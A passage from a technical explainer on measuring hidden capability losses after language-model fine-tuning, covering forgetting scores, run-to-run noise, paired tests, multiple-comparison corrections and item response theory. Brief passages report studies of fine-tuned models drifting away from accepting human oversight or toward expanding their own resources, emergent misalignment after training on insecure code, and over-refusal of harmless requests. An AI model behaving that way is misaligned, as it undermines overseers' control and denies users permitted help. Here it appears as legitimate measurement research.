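Most of these losses are low on the study's own scale. Harmon and colleagues conclude that ordinary post-training causes far less forgetting than earlier continual-learning experiments suggested. Models trained on narrow data lost the most. OpenMath2, trained on mathematics, lost 28.8 percent, and two models trained on programming problems lost 14.9 and 17.7 percent. None of the comparisons isolates the effect of safety tuning.

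The gains were largest in mathematics. The general-purpose models gained 16 to 19 percent of the multiple-choice items after instruction tuning, and base models gained about 50 percent of the written-answer problems after reasoning training in four of the five cases. The losses were concentrated in two groups the researchers labelled culture and knowledge.

| Lost items after instruction tuning (%) | Culture | Knowledge | Liberal arts | All groups |
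|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.5 | 15.0 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 14.0 | 23.4 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 15.2 | 15.3 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3 | 20.6 | 7.6 | 10.8 |

This is weak evidence of a loss of cultural knowledge, because the culture group contains only two tasks, one on sports and one on recommending films, and the knowledge group includes an object-counting exercise and a reading-comprehension test. World religions, history, geography and politics are all in the liberal arts group, where losses were at most about half as large. The researchers also grouped tasks partly by similar patterns of forgetting, so some of the contrast between groups comes from the grouping itself.

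Some of the gains and losses may also come from differences in prompting. Harmon and colleagues gave base models worked examples but told instruction-tuned models to reason step by step. On MMLU, the base models answered without writing out any reasoning. When base models were given the chat-style prompt instead, the coding models appeared to forget much more, largely because they wrote their answers as program code that the scoring software could not read.

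Answer format also explains part of the largest losses. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct often failed to follow the prompt and sometimes produced stray text in several languages. The programming models tended to reply with a number when the prompt required an option's letter. Using a second language model to extract the answers reduced the outliers, but the overall trends remained. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that a lost item may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has.

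The 2026 version tests the correction for guessing against a stricter count, which includes only items on which two runs agree both before and after training. The two measures are highly correlated across subdomains, which supports their ranking of which subdomains the model forgot most but doesn't show whether the correction is the right size.

Two of the findings conflict with other work. Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference in forgetting between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, whereas *Retaining by Doing*, an ICML paper, reports that reinforcement learning consistently causes less forgetting in Llama and Qwen models. Harmon and colleagues compared published models that also differ in their data and starting points, which could hide such an effect. *Retaining by Doing* was designed to compare the two methods systematically, so it is better evidence on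 this question.

The other conflict is over merging. Lin and colleagues found that averaging the weights from before and after RLHF was the best simple remedy for the alignment tax, but Harmon and colleagues found that merging two checkpoints did not reliably help. A likely reason is that training had moved the weights much further in the two cases where merging failed (by about 20 and 87 percent of their original size) than in the case where it worked moderately well (1.8 percent).

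### Solutions that appear and disappear during training

A matched pair shows only the two ends of a training stage. A model may learn to solve a problem halfway through and fail it again by the end, and a comparison of the endpoints will record the item as wrong both times. Li and colleagues call this temporal forgetting and measure it with two scores:

- The Ever Correct Score, P<sub>ECS</sub>, is the percentage of questions that at least one saved checkpoint answered correctly.
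- The Temporal Forgetting Score, P<sub>TFS</sub>, is the percentage that some checkpoint answered correctly but the final one did not.

If P<sub>FT</sub> is the final model's accuracy, then

P<sub>TFS</sub> = P<sub>ECS</sub> − P<sub>FT</sub>

They trained three Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 problems, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning, and saved eight checkpoints along the way. To limit random variation, they always used each checkpoint's most likely next token.

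| Model and training | OlympiadBench: final accuracy / temporal forgetting (%) | MATH-500: final accuracy / temporal forgetting (%) | GPQA: final accuracy / temporal forgetting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 39.7 / 19.0 | 73.8 / 15.8 | 33.8 / 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 40.1 / 15.7 | 69.8 / 16.8 | 25.3 / 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reinforcement learning | 18.8 / 17.3 | 55.6 / 17.4 | 26.8 / 45.5 |
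| Qwen2.5-1.5B, supervised | 11.0 / 15.0 | 36.2 / 29.8 | 13.1 / 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reinforcement learning | 41.0 / 16.3 | 79.8 / 6.4 | 32.8 / 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, supervised | 43.9 / 19.0 | 76.4 / 14.2 | 30.8 / 49.0 |

The range from 6.4 to 56.1 percent is a share of all questions, according to the paper's definition and results, although the abstract describes it as a share of the final model's errors. As shares of those errors, the same two cases are 32 and 75 percent.

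The GPQA figures are weak evidence of forgotten solutions, because each question has only four options. A model that guessed at random at each of eight checkpoints would get 90 percent of the questions right at least once but only 25 percent right at the last checkpoint, so its temporal forgetting score would be 65 percent. The model that scored 56.1 percent had a final accuracy of 25.3 percent, about the same as guessing. On the two mathematics benchmarks, where lucky guesses are much rarer, temporal forgetting was between 6.4 and 29.8 percent. Temporal forgetting scores also depend on the number of checkpoints, because each extra one can raise the Ever Correct Score but never lower it.

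A further experiment suggests that the checkpoints differ in which problems they can solve. Li and colleagues drew 64 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-7B, either all from the final checkpoint or spread over eight checkpoints. Using eight checkpoints raised the share of problems solved at least once by more than 19 points on the 2024 AIME, 13 on AMC and 4 on the 2025 AIME. Both methods used the same number of attempts, so extra chances to guess correctly do not explain the gain. On a 30-problem AIME set, however, four points is only about one problem.

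### Loss as a share of initially correct items

F divides the lost items by all items, including those the model never got right. Someone who wants to know how much of its earlier competence survived needs a different denominator:

Loss among initially correct items = (lost items) / (lost items + retained items) = F / a<sub>pre</sub>

Subtracting this from one gives the share that remained correct, which Cho and colleagues call Retention. The last column of the learning-rate table above is 100 percent minus Retention.

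The choice of denominator can change a comparison considerably. Two DeepSeek-R1 distillations, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, lost 19.3 and 18.8 percent of all items in Harmon and colleagues' culture group. By the ceiling formula, the smaller model had known only 46.3 percent of those items beforehand and the larger one 78.9 percent, so the smaller model lost about 42 percent of what it knew and the larger one about 24 percent. Harmon and colleagues describe their measure as a fraction of the items a model "genuinely knew before", although their formula divides by all items.

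Nobody can work out this loss from two average scores. The four outcomes have four shares, and these must add up to one. The average before training fixes the sum of retained and lost items, and the average afterwards fixes the sum of retained and gained items. That makes three equations for four unknowns. The averages only limit the possible loss to a range:

max(a<sub>pre</sub> − a<sub>post</sub>, 0) / a<sub>pre</sub> ≤ loss ≤ min(a<sub>pre</sub>, 1 − a<sub>post</sub>) / a<sub>pre</sub>

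A model that scores 70 percent both before and after training could have lost anywhere from zero to 43 percent of its original right answers. If its score falls from 80 to 70 percent, the loss is between 12.5 and 37.5 percent. Calculating the exact loss requires one more number, such as how many items both checkpoints answered correctly, which developers who publish only averages don't provide.

With item-level results, a researcher can also compute this share for a single skill group. The measure is coarse when the group is small. If the model initially got only 20 items right, each lost item adds five percentage points. The measure is also biased towards finding losses, because some of the initially correct answers were lucky, and random variation between runs will turn some of them wrong even if the model has not changed.

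## Which changed answers are real losses and which are chance?

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of passing each of 1,000 items, and training leaves those chances unchanged. If the answers before and after are independent, the chance of a pass followed by a failure is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 percent. On average, 210 items will look lost and another 210 will look gained.

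Averaging smooths out this noise because gains and losses nearly cancel, so the two scores will usually be within about four points of each other. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that model rankings often look stable only because they average over many items, each with substantial noise.

### How many answers change by chance

The 21 percent figure assumes that all items are equally hard for the model. Real benchmarks contain many items that a model almost always passes or almost always fails, and those rarely change. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that a U-shaped curve describes the distribution of pass rates across items well. For a model that averages 70 percent, the curve implies that 10.5 percent of the items will look lost and 10.5 percent gained, half as many as in the simple example. On multiple-choice tests where a model does little better than guessing, Wang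 found that the noise was closer to what the simple calculation predicts.

Setting a model's temperature to zero removes the randomness from its choice of words, so it always takes the most likely next piece of text. Some answers still change between runs because computers round numbers as they add them, and a different order of addition can change which of two close options ranks first. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran the same Llama model at temperature zero on 25,282 items. An identical rerun changed the result on 1.3 percent of them. Using different software, different hardware, or one chip instead of eight changed the result on 2.4 to 2.8 percent.

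With the other software, about 3 percent of the right answers became wrong. Cho and colleagues measured a loss of the same size after their mildest training, on a different model and tests. Without a rerun for comparison, a loss that small is weak evidence that training did anything. Harmon and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, and their correction for guessing does not measure this kind of variation.

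### Why items chosen for being correct look worse later

Some of a model's passes are lucky, so if we select the items it passed, we include some that it may fail on the next attempt. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If every item has a 70 percent chance of a pass, an unchanged model will pass only 70 percent of the selected items the second time. With Wang's curve, it will pass 85 percent, so it will seem to have lost 15 percent of what it knew. On the items it failed the first time, it will seem to improve from zero to 35 percent.

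To avoid counting chance changes as losses, a developer can test the untuned model twice, select the items it passed in the first run, and compare the tuned model's pass rate on those items with the untuned model's pass rate in the second run. If the untuned model passes 85 percent of them in its second run and the tuned model passes 80 percent, the estimated loss is 5 points. Using the first run as the baseline would give a loss of 20 points, because the untuned model passed every selected item in that run.

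Picking the skill group with the largest drop also tends to overstate that drop. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice and looked for changes in traits such as willingness to accept human oversight. In a preliminary run covering seven traits, the largest fall, about 18 points, was in how often a model declined to expand its own resources. Kaplan then wrote new questions for that trait, and the fall shrank to 12 points. The preliminary estimate had an interval from about 7 to 30 points, so the two results do not conflict. But 12 is the better estimate, because the new questions played no part in picking the trait.

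### Repeated answers and null runs

Asking each item several times reduces the noise. If the model's true chance of passing an item is p, the share of passes in K independent answers has a standard error, or typical error, of

SE = √(p(1 − p) / K)

At p = 0.7, the standard error is 46 percentage points with one answer and 14 with ten. Reducing it to 5 points takes 84 answers, so measuring single items precisely takes a lot of compute.

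An average over many items needs fewer repeats. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) considers a case where the chances of passing each item are spread evenly between zero and one. Compared with one answer per item, two answers cut the variance of the average by a third, and four cut it by half. Repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which items happen to be in the benchmark.

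Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for repeated answers. It tests a different setting from the one people may use, and Miller shows that it can turn noise that repeated answers would reduce into noise that they cannot. In the same case, temperature zero would make the model always pass or always fail each true-or-false item, which would triple the part of the variance that repeated answers cannot remove.

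A null run measures the remaining noise directly. The researcher tests the unchanged model twice and analyses the two runs as if training had happened between them, so any difference is a false alarm.

Kaplan's study is a good example to follow. It covered 40 combinations of model version and settings, and each answered every question twice. For each trait, Kaplan calculated a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between each combination's two runs. The true difference is zero, so about 5 percent of the intervals, or two of 40, should exclude zero by chance. Two did for the trait about resources, one for accepting oversight and none for refusing harmful requests, so the method did not raise too many false alarms.

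A null run measures only the noise from sources that differ between its two halves. Kaplan found that scores for the same unmodified model differed by up to about three points between servers. Two runs on one server would not reveal that difference. If the tuned and untuned models run on different servers, the two halves of the null run should too.

Training can also make a model's answers more variable. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked four models the same 228 questions ten times each, before and after fine-tuning. Two of them, GPT-4o and Qwen3, gave conflicting answers to the same question more often after fine-tuning. In such cases, a null run on the untuned model alone would underestimate the noise in the comparison, so the tuned model needs one too.

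### Standard errors for a matched pair

A matched pair has an advantage over two unrelated models, because both members find many of the same items easy or hard. Treating their scores as separate samples ignores this overlap and exaggerates the uncertainty. The paired standard error uses the difference on each item instead. With F and BT again the shares of lost and gained items among N items, it is

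SE<sub>paired</sub> = √((F + BT − (F − BT)²) / N)

Suppose a model's score on 1,000 items falls from 70 to 68 percent because it gets 60 items wrong that it used to get right, and 40 right that it used to get wrong. The paired standard error is 1.0 point, and the 95 percent interval for the loss is from just above zero to 4.0 points. Treating the two scores as separate samples would give a standard error of 2.1 points and an interval from a gain of 2.1 points to a loss of 6.1.

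Both calculations assume that the items are independent, but many benchmarks contain questions that share a passage or are translations of one problem. Miller uses clustered standard errors to account for correlated scores on related questions. On DROP, the reading test from the InstructGPT comparison, clustering raised the standard error of one model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

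### McNemar's test and losses that cancel

The psychologist and statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for paired results in 1947. It ignores every item with the same result both times and asks whether losses and gains are equally likely among the rest. With b lost items and c gained items, the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

For 60 lost and 40 gained, this is 20² / 100, or 4. If training had no net effect, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5 percent of the time, so the loss is just significant by the usual convention. However, the formula is an approximation. An exact calculation, which treats each changed item as a fair coin toss, gives a 5.7 percent probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction, and a 2.8 percent probability of 60 or more losses.

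Kübler and colleagues recommend using the exact test to look only for losses. This is reasonable if the researcher decides to do so before seeing whether the score rose or fell. With many items, the test can detect very small losses. For example, Kübler and colleagues found a statistically significant drop of 0.29 points in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model after reducing the precision of some of its stored numbers.

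McNemar's test measures the net change, so it can miss the same losses as the average score. With 100 lost and 100 gained items, its statistic is 0, even if all 100 lost items needed the same skill.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found many such cases among models that developers had compressed to make them cheaper to run. The compressed model scored exactly the same as the original in 145 of 1,707 comparisons, but some of its answers had changed in 128 of those 145. In the most extreme case, 17.17 percent of 198 answers went from right to wrong and the same number went from wrong to right. The statistical test correctly showed no evidence of a net change.

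Kübler and colleagues argue against judging a model by how many of its answers change, since reruns also change some answers and no theory predicts how many to expect. In their study, one compressed Llama model had no measurable drop in accuracy, although 8.7 percent of its answers changed, and they treat an alarm about it as a probable false positive. That is reasonable if the only concern is overall accuracy, but compression clearly altered some answers, since an identical rerun changed only 1.3 percent.

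Null runs can supply the missing benchmark for comparison. If a researcher samples each model at least twice, with independent answers, then

(disagreement between the models) − (average disagreement within each model) = average of (p<sub>i</sub> − q<sub>i</sub>)²

where p<sub>i</sub> and q<sub>i</sub> are the chances of passing item i before and after training. Squaring removes the sign, so losses and gains can no longer cancel. In the opening example, the models disagree on 42 percent of the items and each disagrees with itself on 42 percent, which leaves zero. Wang's method estimates nearly the same quantity. It is not sensitive to mild damage, since a ten-point change on every item adds only one point of disagreement. It also does not show which items belong together. For that, a researcher can apply McNemar's test within a skill group, where a loss has fewer unrelated gains to cancel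 it.

### What a test could have missed

A result of "no significant loss" means little unless the test could have detected a loss that matters. The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that a study would find with a chosen probability, usually 80 percent. With the usual 5 percent limit on false alarms in a two-sided test, it is about 2.8 standard errors. For a matched pair with one answer per item, that is roughly

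δ = 2.8 √(f / N)

where f is the share of items that change in either direction. With 1,000 items, δ is 2.8 points if 10 percent of the items change and 5.7 points if 42 percent do. A null run gives a lower estimate of f before the tuned model exists, so a developer can state δ in advance and add items or repeat answers if it is too large. In one of Miller's examples, a 198-item test can detect a change of 13.2 points with one answer per item and 7.5 points with ten.

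Kaplan reported minimum detectable changes from about 2.5 to 23 points, depending on the trait and the model. Readers can use these figures to interpret a null result, but Kaplan calculated them after the experiments, too late to help decide how many questions to write.

Costa and Vicente fine-tuned four models on insecure code, which makes models misbehave in unrelated conversations. They then checked for a general loss of ability using 228 MMLU questions, four from each of its 57 subjects. None of the models showed a statistically detectable loss. GPT-4o and Qwen3 each fell by about 2.3 points, with 95 percent intervals that included zero. If those intervals are roughly symmetric, they also include a loss of about 4.6 points. The check makes a collapse in general ability unlikely, but four questions are too few to judge a single subject.

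To show that a loss is negligible, a developer has to specify the largest loss that counts as negligible and then show that the actual loss is smaller. Singh recommends an equivalence test, which requires the 90 percent confidence interval to lie entirely within a margin chosen beforehand. None of the 16 published equivalence claims that Singh examined stated a numerical margin in advance.

Singh calculates that 2,164 MMLU items give an 80 percent chance of establishing equivalence within two points, assuming that 14 percent of items change and the true difference is zero. The actual chance is about 60 percent, because the confidence interval must clear both ends of the margin and Singh's formula allows for failure at only one. Reaching 80 percent would take about 3,000 items.

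### Searching many items or skill groups

Searching for a hidden loss means running many tests, and each one is another chance for a false alarm. If a researcher tests all 57 MMLU subjects at the 5 percent level and the model has not changed, about three subjects will appear to show a loss on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 95 percent. Testing each of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 items separately could produce about 600 false alarms.

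Family-wise control limits the chance of making even one false claim across a set of tests. The Bonferroni method does this by dividing the 5 percent limit on each p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed) by the number of tests. Holm's method applies that same limit to the smallest p-value, then divides by one fewer test for each larger p-value and stops at the first one that exceeds its limit. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni and can detect more changes. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026), a study of models that edit programs directly, uses Holm's method for 18 tests on six models.

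False-discovery control accepts some false alarms but limits their expected share among the reported findings. The usual procedure, from Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a limit of 0.05 × k / m for the p-value at rank k among m tests. The researcher finds the last p-value within its limit and reports that group and every group ranked before it. Here are the three methods applied to ten invented skill groups.

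| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | False-discovery limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 0.0055 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 |
| 3 | 0.0120 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 |
| 4 | 0.0180 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 |
| 5 | 0.0400 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 |
| 6–10 | above 0.20 | 0.0050 | 0.0100–0.0500 | 0.0300–0.0500 |
| **Groups reported** | 5 without correction | 1 | 2 | 4 |

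Kübler and colleagues offer another way to control the family-wise error rate when a loss may affect only one benchmark. Their program finds the benchmark with the largest loss relative to its noise. It then simulates fair coin tosses for the changed items in every benchmark and counts how often the largest simulated loss is at least as big. For one compressed Llama model, the test on all items together gave a p-value of 0.21, while the test of the largest loss gave 0.014. This suggests a loss on one benchmark that was diluted when all the items were pooled. But this was one of ten variants of the same model, and the chance that at least one of ten undamaged variants would have a p-value that low is roughly 13 percent.

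Family-wise control suits a decision that depends on a single finding, such as whether to delay a release. False-discovery control suits a first search through dozens of skill groups, if the researcher then retests the reported groups on new items. The retest matters because chance tends to exaggerate the loss in the groups with the smallest p-values. No correction works if the researcher forms the groups after seeing which items the model lost, since one can make almost any set of lost items look like a skill.

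## How does item response theory estimate ability from individual answers?

Item response theory (IRT) predicts each answer from the model's ability and the item's properties, so an unexpected failure provides different information from an expected one. Counting lost and gained items instead gives every item equal weight, whether nearly all models pass it or almost none do.

### From one item property to three

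The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each item a single property, its difficulty b. The chance that model i passes item j is

P(Y<sub>ij</sub> = 1) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

Under the Rasch model, the chance of passing an item depends only on the gap between ability θ and the item's difficulty. It is 50 percent when the two are equal, 73 percent when ability is one unit higher, and 27 percent when it is one unit lower. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a pass by about 2.7 on every item. *Models*, another chapter of Stanford AIMS Lab's measurement textbook, shows that difficulty therefore cancels out of a comparison between two models. If the Rasch model fits, a developer can compare models that answered different items, as long as the difficulties are known.

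The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a, which sets how quickly the chance rises with ability:

P(Y<sub>ij</sub> = 1) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a<sub>j</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

The three-parameter model also allows for guessing. Its extra parameter c is the chance that a very weak model passes anyway, which should be about 25 percent on a four-option question:

P(Y<sub>ij</sub> = 1) = c<sub>j</sub> + (1 − c<sub>j</sub>) / (1 + e<sup>−a<sub>j</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

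Here are the three predictions for an item of difficulty zero.

| Ability θ | Rasch (%) | Two parameters, a = 2 (%) | Three parameters, a = 2, c = 0.25 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12 | 2 | 26 |
| −1 | 27 | 12 | 34 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 63 |
| 1 | 73 | 88 | 91 |
| 2 | 88 | 98 | 99 |

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, compared these versions on eight safety benchmarks. On every benchmark, a statistical test rejected the assumption that all items discriminate equally, and the estimated discriminations varied about tenfold within each. The Rasch model still scored better on seven of the eight under a criterion that heavily penalises extra parameters, but the researchers attributed this to the size of the penalty and used the two-parameter model. Adding a guessing parameter helped on only one benchmark. That result is weak evidence about exams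 like MMLU, because the models in this study wrote free-text answers and had no options to guess from.

### Estimating item properties and scoring a new model

Calibration means estimating the item properties from the answers of many models. Nobody knows the models' abilities beforehand either, so the software has to work out both. A common method, marginal maximum likelihood, assumes that abilities follow a bell curve and proceeds roughly as follows:

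1. Start with rough item properties, for example by calling an item hard if few models pass it.
2. For each model, calculate how probable each level of ability is, given its answers and the current item properties.
3. Adjust the item properties so that they predict the answers of all the models as well as possible.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle.

The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. *Model estimation*, an online chapter on IRT, points out that adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions. Researchers usually fix the scale by setting the mean of the abilities to zero and their standard deviation to one.

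A matched pair of models is far too small a sample for calibration. Each item has only four possible patterns of answers, which are not enough to estimate its difficulty, let alone its discrimination. The developer therefore calibrates the items on other models, holds the items' properties fixed, and uses them to score both models in the pair.

Scoring means finding the ability that makes the model's actual answers most probable. In the two-parameter model, this is the value of θ at which

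Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>j</sub> Y<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>j</sub> P<sub>j</sub>(θ)

The left side is the model's total, with each pass weighted by the item's discrimination. The right side is the weighted total that the formula predicts for a model of ability θ. An example from *Model estimation* has three items:

| Item | Discrimination a | Difficulty b | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −1.5 | Right |
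| 2 | 1.5 | 0.0 | Right |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | Wrong |

The weighted total is 2.5, and the ability that predicts this total is 0.84. A model that passed items 1 and 3 but failed item 2 would also have two right answers, but its weighted total would be 3.0 and its estimated ability 1.25. The standard error of an estimate is

SE(θ) = 1 / √(Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>j</sub>² P<sub>j</sub>(1 − P<sub>j</sub>))

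For the first model it is 0.94, so three items provide very little information. An item provides the most information when its difficulty is close to the model's ability, because the outcome is then hardest to predict. A model that answers every item correctly has no finite ability estimate unless the researcher assumes a likely range of abilities in advance, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did.

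### What a single ability adds and what it misses

IRT helps in studying hidden losses because it does not compress differences near the top of a benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 equally difficult items that follow the Rasch model. A fall from 98 to 96 percent correct then corresponds to a drop of 0.71 in ability, while a fall from 50 to 48 percent corresponds to a drop of only 0.08, although both lower the average score by two points. The estimate of the first drop is less precise, because items that a model nearly always passes contain little information about its ability, but the drop is still about 2.6 standard errors, compared with 0.9 for the second.

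In all three item response models, as long as the discriminations are positive, the language model with higher ability is more likely to answer any given item correctly. A loss confined to one skill can break this rule. For example, if tuning makes a model worse at chemistry but slightly better at everything else, no single number can describe the difference between the tuned and untuned versions.

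Stanford AIMS Lab notes that researchers can test such assumptions directly on language models by repeating each item, which does not work with people because they remember the questions. If one model does better on some items and a second model does better on others, by more than sampling error can explain, a single ability does not fit their answers.

The earlier invented benchmark, where the model kept its total of 700 passes but fell from 70 to 50 percent on the 100 skill items, shows what happens if a developer uses a single ability anyway. Under the Rasch model only the total counts, so the estimated ability is exactly the same both times. With two parameters, the result depends on how sharply the skill's items discriminate. Assume that the untuned model had a 70 percent chance on every item and that all the other items have a discrimination of 1:

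| Discrimination of the skill's items | Weighted total before | Weighted total after | Change in estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 665 | 675 | +0.05 |
| 1 | 700 | 700 | 0 |
| 2 | 770 | 750 | −0.07 |

The damaged model may seem slightly more able, equally able or slightly less able. Even the fall of 0.07 is smaller than the standard error of the difference, about 0.09.

Shortened tests make narrow capability losses even harder to detect. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated full scores on several safety benchmarks from about ten items, always choosing the item most informative about the model's ability. This cut costs by 97 to 99 percent. The method works because results on the items within a benchmark are largely correlated. A loss that affects only one skill breaks that pattern, and a ten-item test may include no questions that need that skill.

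### Several abilities at once

Multidimensional IRT gives each model several abilities and each item a separate discrimination for each of them. With two abilities, the formula is

P(Y<sub>ij</sub> = 1) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(a<sub>j1</sub>θ<sub>i1</sub> + a<sub>j2</sub>θ<sub>i2</sub> + d<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

where d is higher for easier items. Take an arithmetic problem written in Swahili, with a discrimination of 1 for both arithmetic and Swahili and d = −1. A model with an ability of 1 in each has a 73 percent chance of solving it. If tuning lowers the model's Swahili to 0, the chance falls to 50 percent. In this version of the formula, an increase in arithmetic from 1 to 2 would make up for the loss entirely, so items that need both skills can still hide it. Items that depend mostly on Swahili would reveal it.

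The loss becomes visible if we estimate a separate ability from the 100 skill items in the invented benchmark. Under the Rasch model with all difficulties at zero, that ability drops from 0.85 to 0, with a standard error of 0.30 for the difference, while the ability estimated from the other 900 items rises by 0.11. But this calculation assumes that we already know which 100 items test the skill.

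An exploratory analysis derives the groups of items from how their results correlate across the calibration models. *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt* explains that the raw output is typically uninterpretable until the researcher rotates the axes. Someone still has to name the dimensions. A more basic limitation for detecting hidden losses is that the analysis finds only dimensions on which the calibration models already differ. If chemistry and physics abilities vary together across all of those models, the analysis will not produce a separate chemistry ability, and its scores cannot show that a model has lost only its chemistry.

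*BenchMIRT* (2026), released in September by the non-profit research institute Ai2, took the exploratory approach. It used 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six of which test general reasoning and ten safety. The method had no information about what each benchmark was meant to test, but it found two main dimensions that matched general reasoning and safety. Ai2 found the same two each time it repeated the analysis.

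Some benchmarks measured something other than what their labels suggest. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias usually grouped with safety tests, had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and almost no correlation with safety. WMDP tests dangerous technical knowledge and counts a refusal or a failure to answer as success. Its scores had a correlation of −0.89 with reasoning, so high scores went with weak reasoning. If safety tuning taught a model to refuse WMDP questions, a developer's analysis of a matched pair might wrongly count part of the change as a loss of reasoning.

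BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79 percent of the answers that Ai2 had held back, compared with 70 percent for a simpler method that assumed a model does about as well on each question as on the benchmark overall. Because the simpler method ignored question difficulty, the nine-point difference shows that item properties are useful for prediction. It does not show that two abilities predict better than one, since an item response model with a single ability would also have used question difficulty.

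Ai2 acknowledges that all the models dated from March 2025 or earlier and that a different choice of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. The plain average was also slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by their performance on held-out questions. The main limitation for detecting hidden losses is that BenchMIRT has only two dimensions, so a model that forgot how to compute molar mass would show only a small drop in its general reasoning score.

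Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for dimensions within safety itself. They tested 192 models and had complete enough data on 134 of them for this part of the analysis. After estimating a separate ability for each of the eight benchmarks, they used factor analysis to see which abilities varied together. Three factors explained 77 percent of the variance, compared with 47 percent for one factor:

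- Refusal strictness covers three tests of refusing harmful requests and, at the opposite end, OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful.
- Truthfulness covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer.
- Contextual harm covers AdvBench and Health-ORSC.

The first factor shows how an average safety score can hide over-refusal. Two of the refusal tests correlated with OR-Bench-Hard at between −0.67 and −0.77, so the models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Averaging the benchmarks makes these gains and losses partly cancel out. The number of factors is less certain. When the researchers fitted a multidimensional model directly to the items, one criterion was best at two dimensions and another kept improving slightly beyond three. They regard only "at least two" as well established.

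The abilities that capability benchmarks measure may be even less distinct. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) followed the MMLU designers' division into science and non-science subjects and modeled a separate ability for each group. Across 1,000 models, the two abilities correlated at 0.965. The two-ability version predicted held-out answers better than the one-ability version, so the difference is real but small.

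Such a high correlation can hide a loss if the scoring method assumes it in advance. Suppose the skill in the invented benchmark normally has a correlation of 0.965 with everything else. A method that assumes this correlation would attribute part of the drop to chance and estimate a fall of about 0.5, instead of the 0.85 estimated from the answers alone. Estimating the skill separately avoids this bias but makes the estimate noisier.

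Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, specified the abilities in advance and in much more detail. They divided mathematics into 35 abilities, covering both areas of knowledge, such as algebra, and processes, such as multi-step problem solving. A language model labelled each item with the abilities it needs, and experts checked a tenth of the labels. The researchers fitted a neural network version of multidimensional IRT to the answers of 41 models on three mathematics benchmarks.

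They measured how well it predicted answers to unseen items by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. This chance was 0.80 to 0.89 within a benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 across benchmarks, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Of the 19 abilities with more than ten items in every benchmark, 14 had at least moderate correlations between all three pairs of benchmarks. Abilities with fewer than ten items gave weak results.

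These figures show that the profiles predict answers, but they are weaker evidence that the 35 abilities are distinct. Strong models tend to beat weak ones at both algebra and geometry, so algebra estimates from two benchmarks would agree even if both mostly reflected general strength. A stricter test would check whether the two algebra estimates agree more closely with each other than with the geometry estimates. For a matched pair, the labels may be the most useful part, because they define skill groups before anyone sees which items the model lost.

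### Answer patterns that do not fit the estimated ability

Models can match on several abilities and still differ on many items. Among the 8,911 pairs of the 134 models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 that a 40-item test could not distinguish on any of the eight benchmarks. These pairs differed on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total.

Random variation explains some of this. When the researchers retested the same model, its scores changed on a median of 2.8 percent of the items in Do-Not-Answer and 25 percent of those in TruthfulQA, where small changes in an answer could easily alter its score. If the other six benchmarks are as stable as Do-Not-Answer, an unchanged model's scores would differ between runs on about 320 items. That leaves a large difference, although a longer test might show different abilities in some of the 41 pairs.

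Person-fit statistics check whether a model's pattern of answers is plausible for its estimated ability. The best known is l<sub>z</sub>, which Fritz Drasgow and colleagues introduced in 1985. With P<sub>j</sub> as the chance of passing item j at the estimated ability, it is

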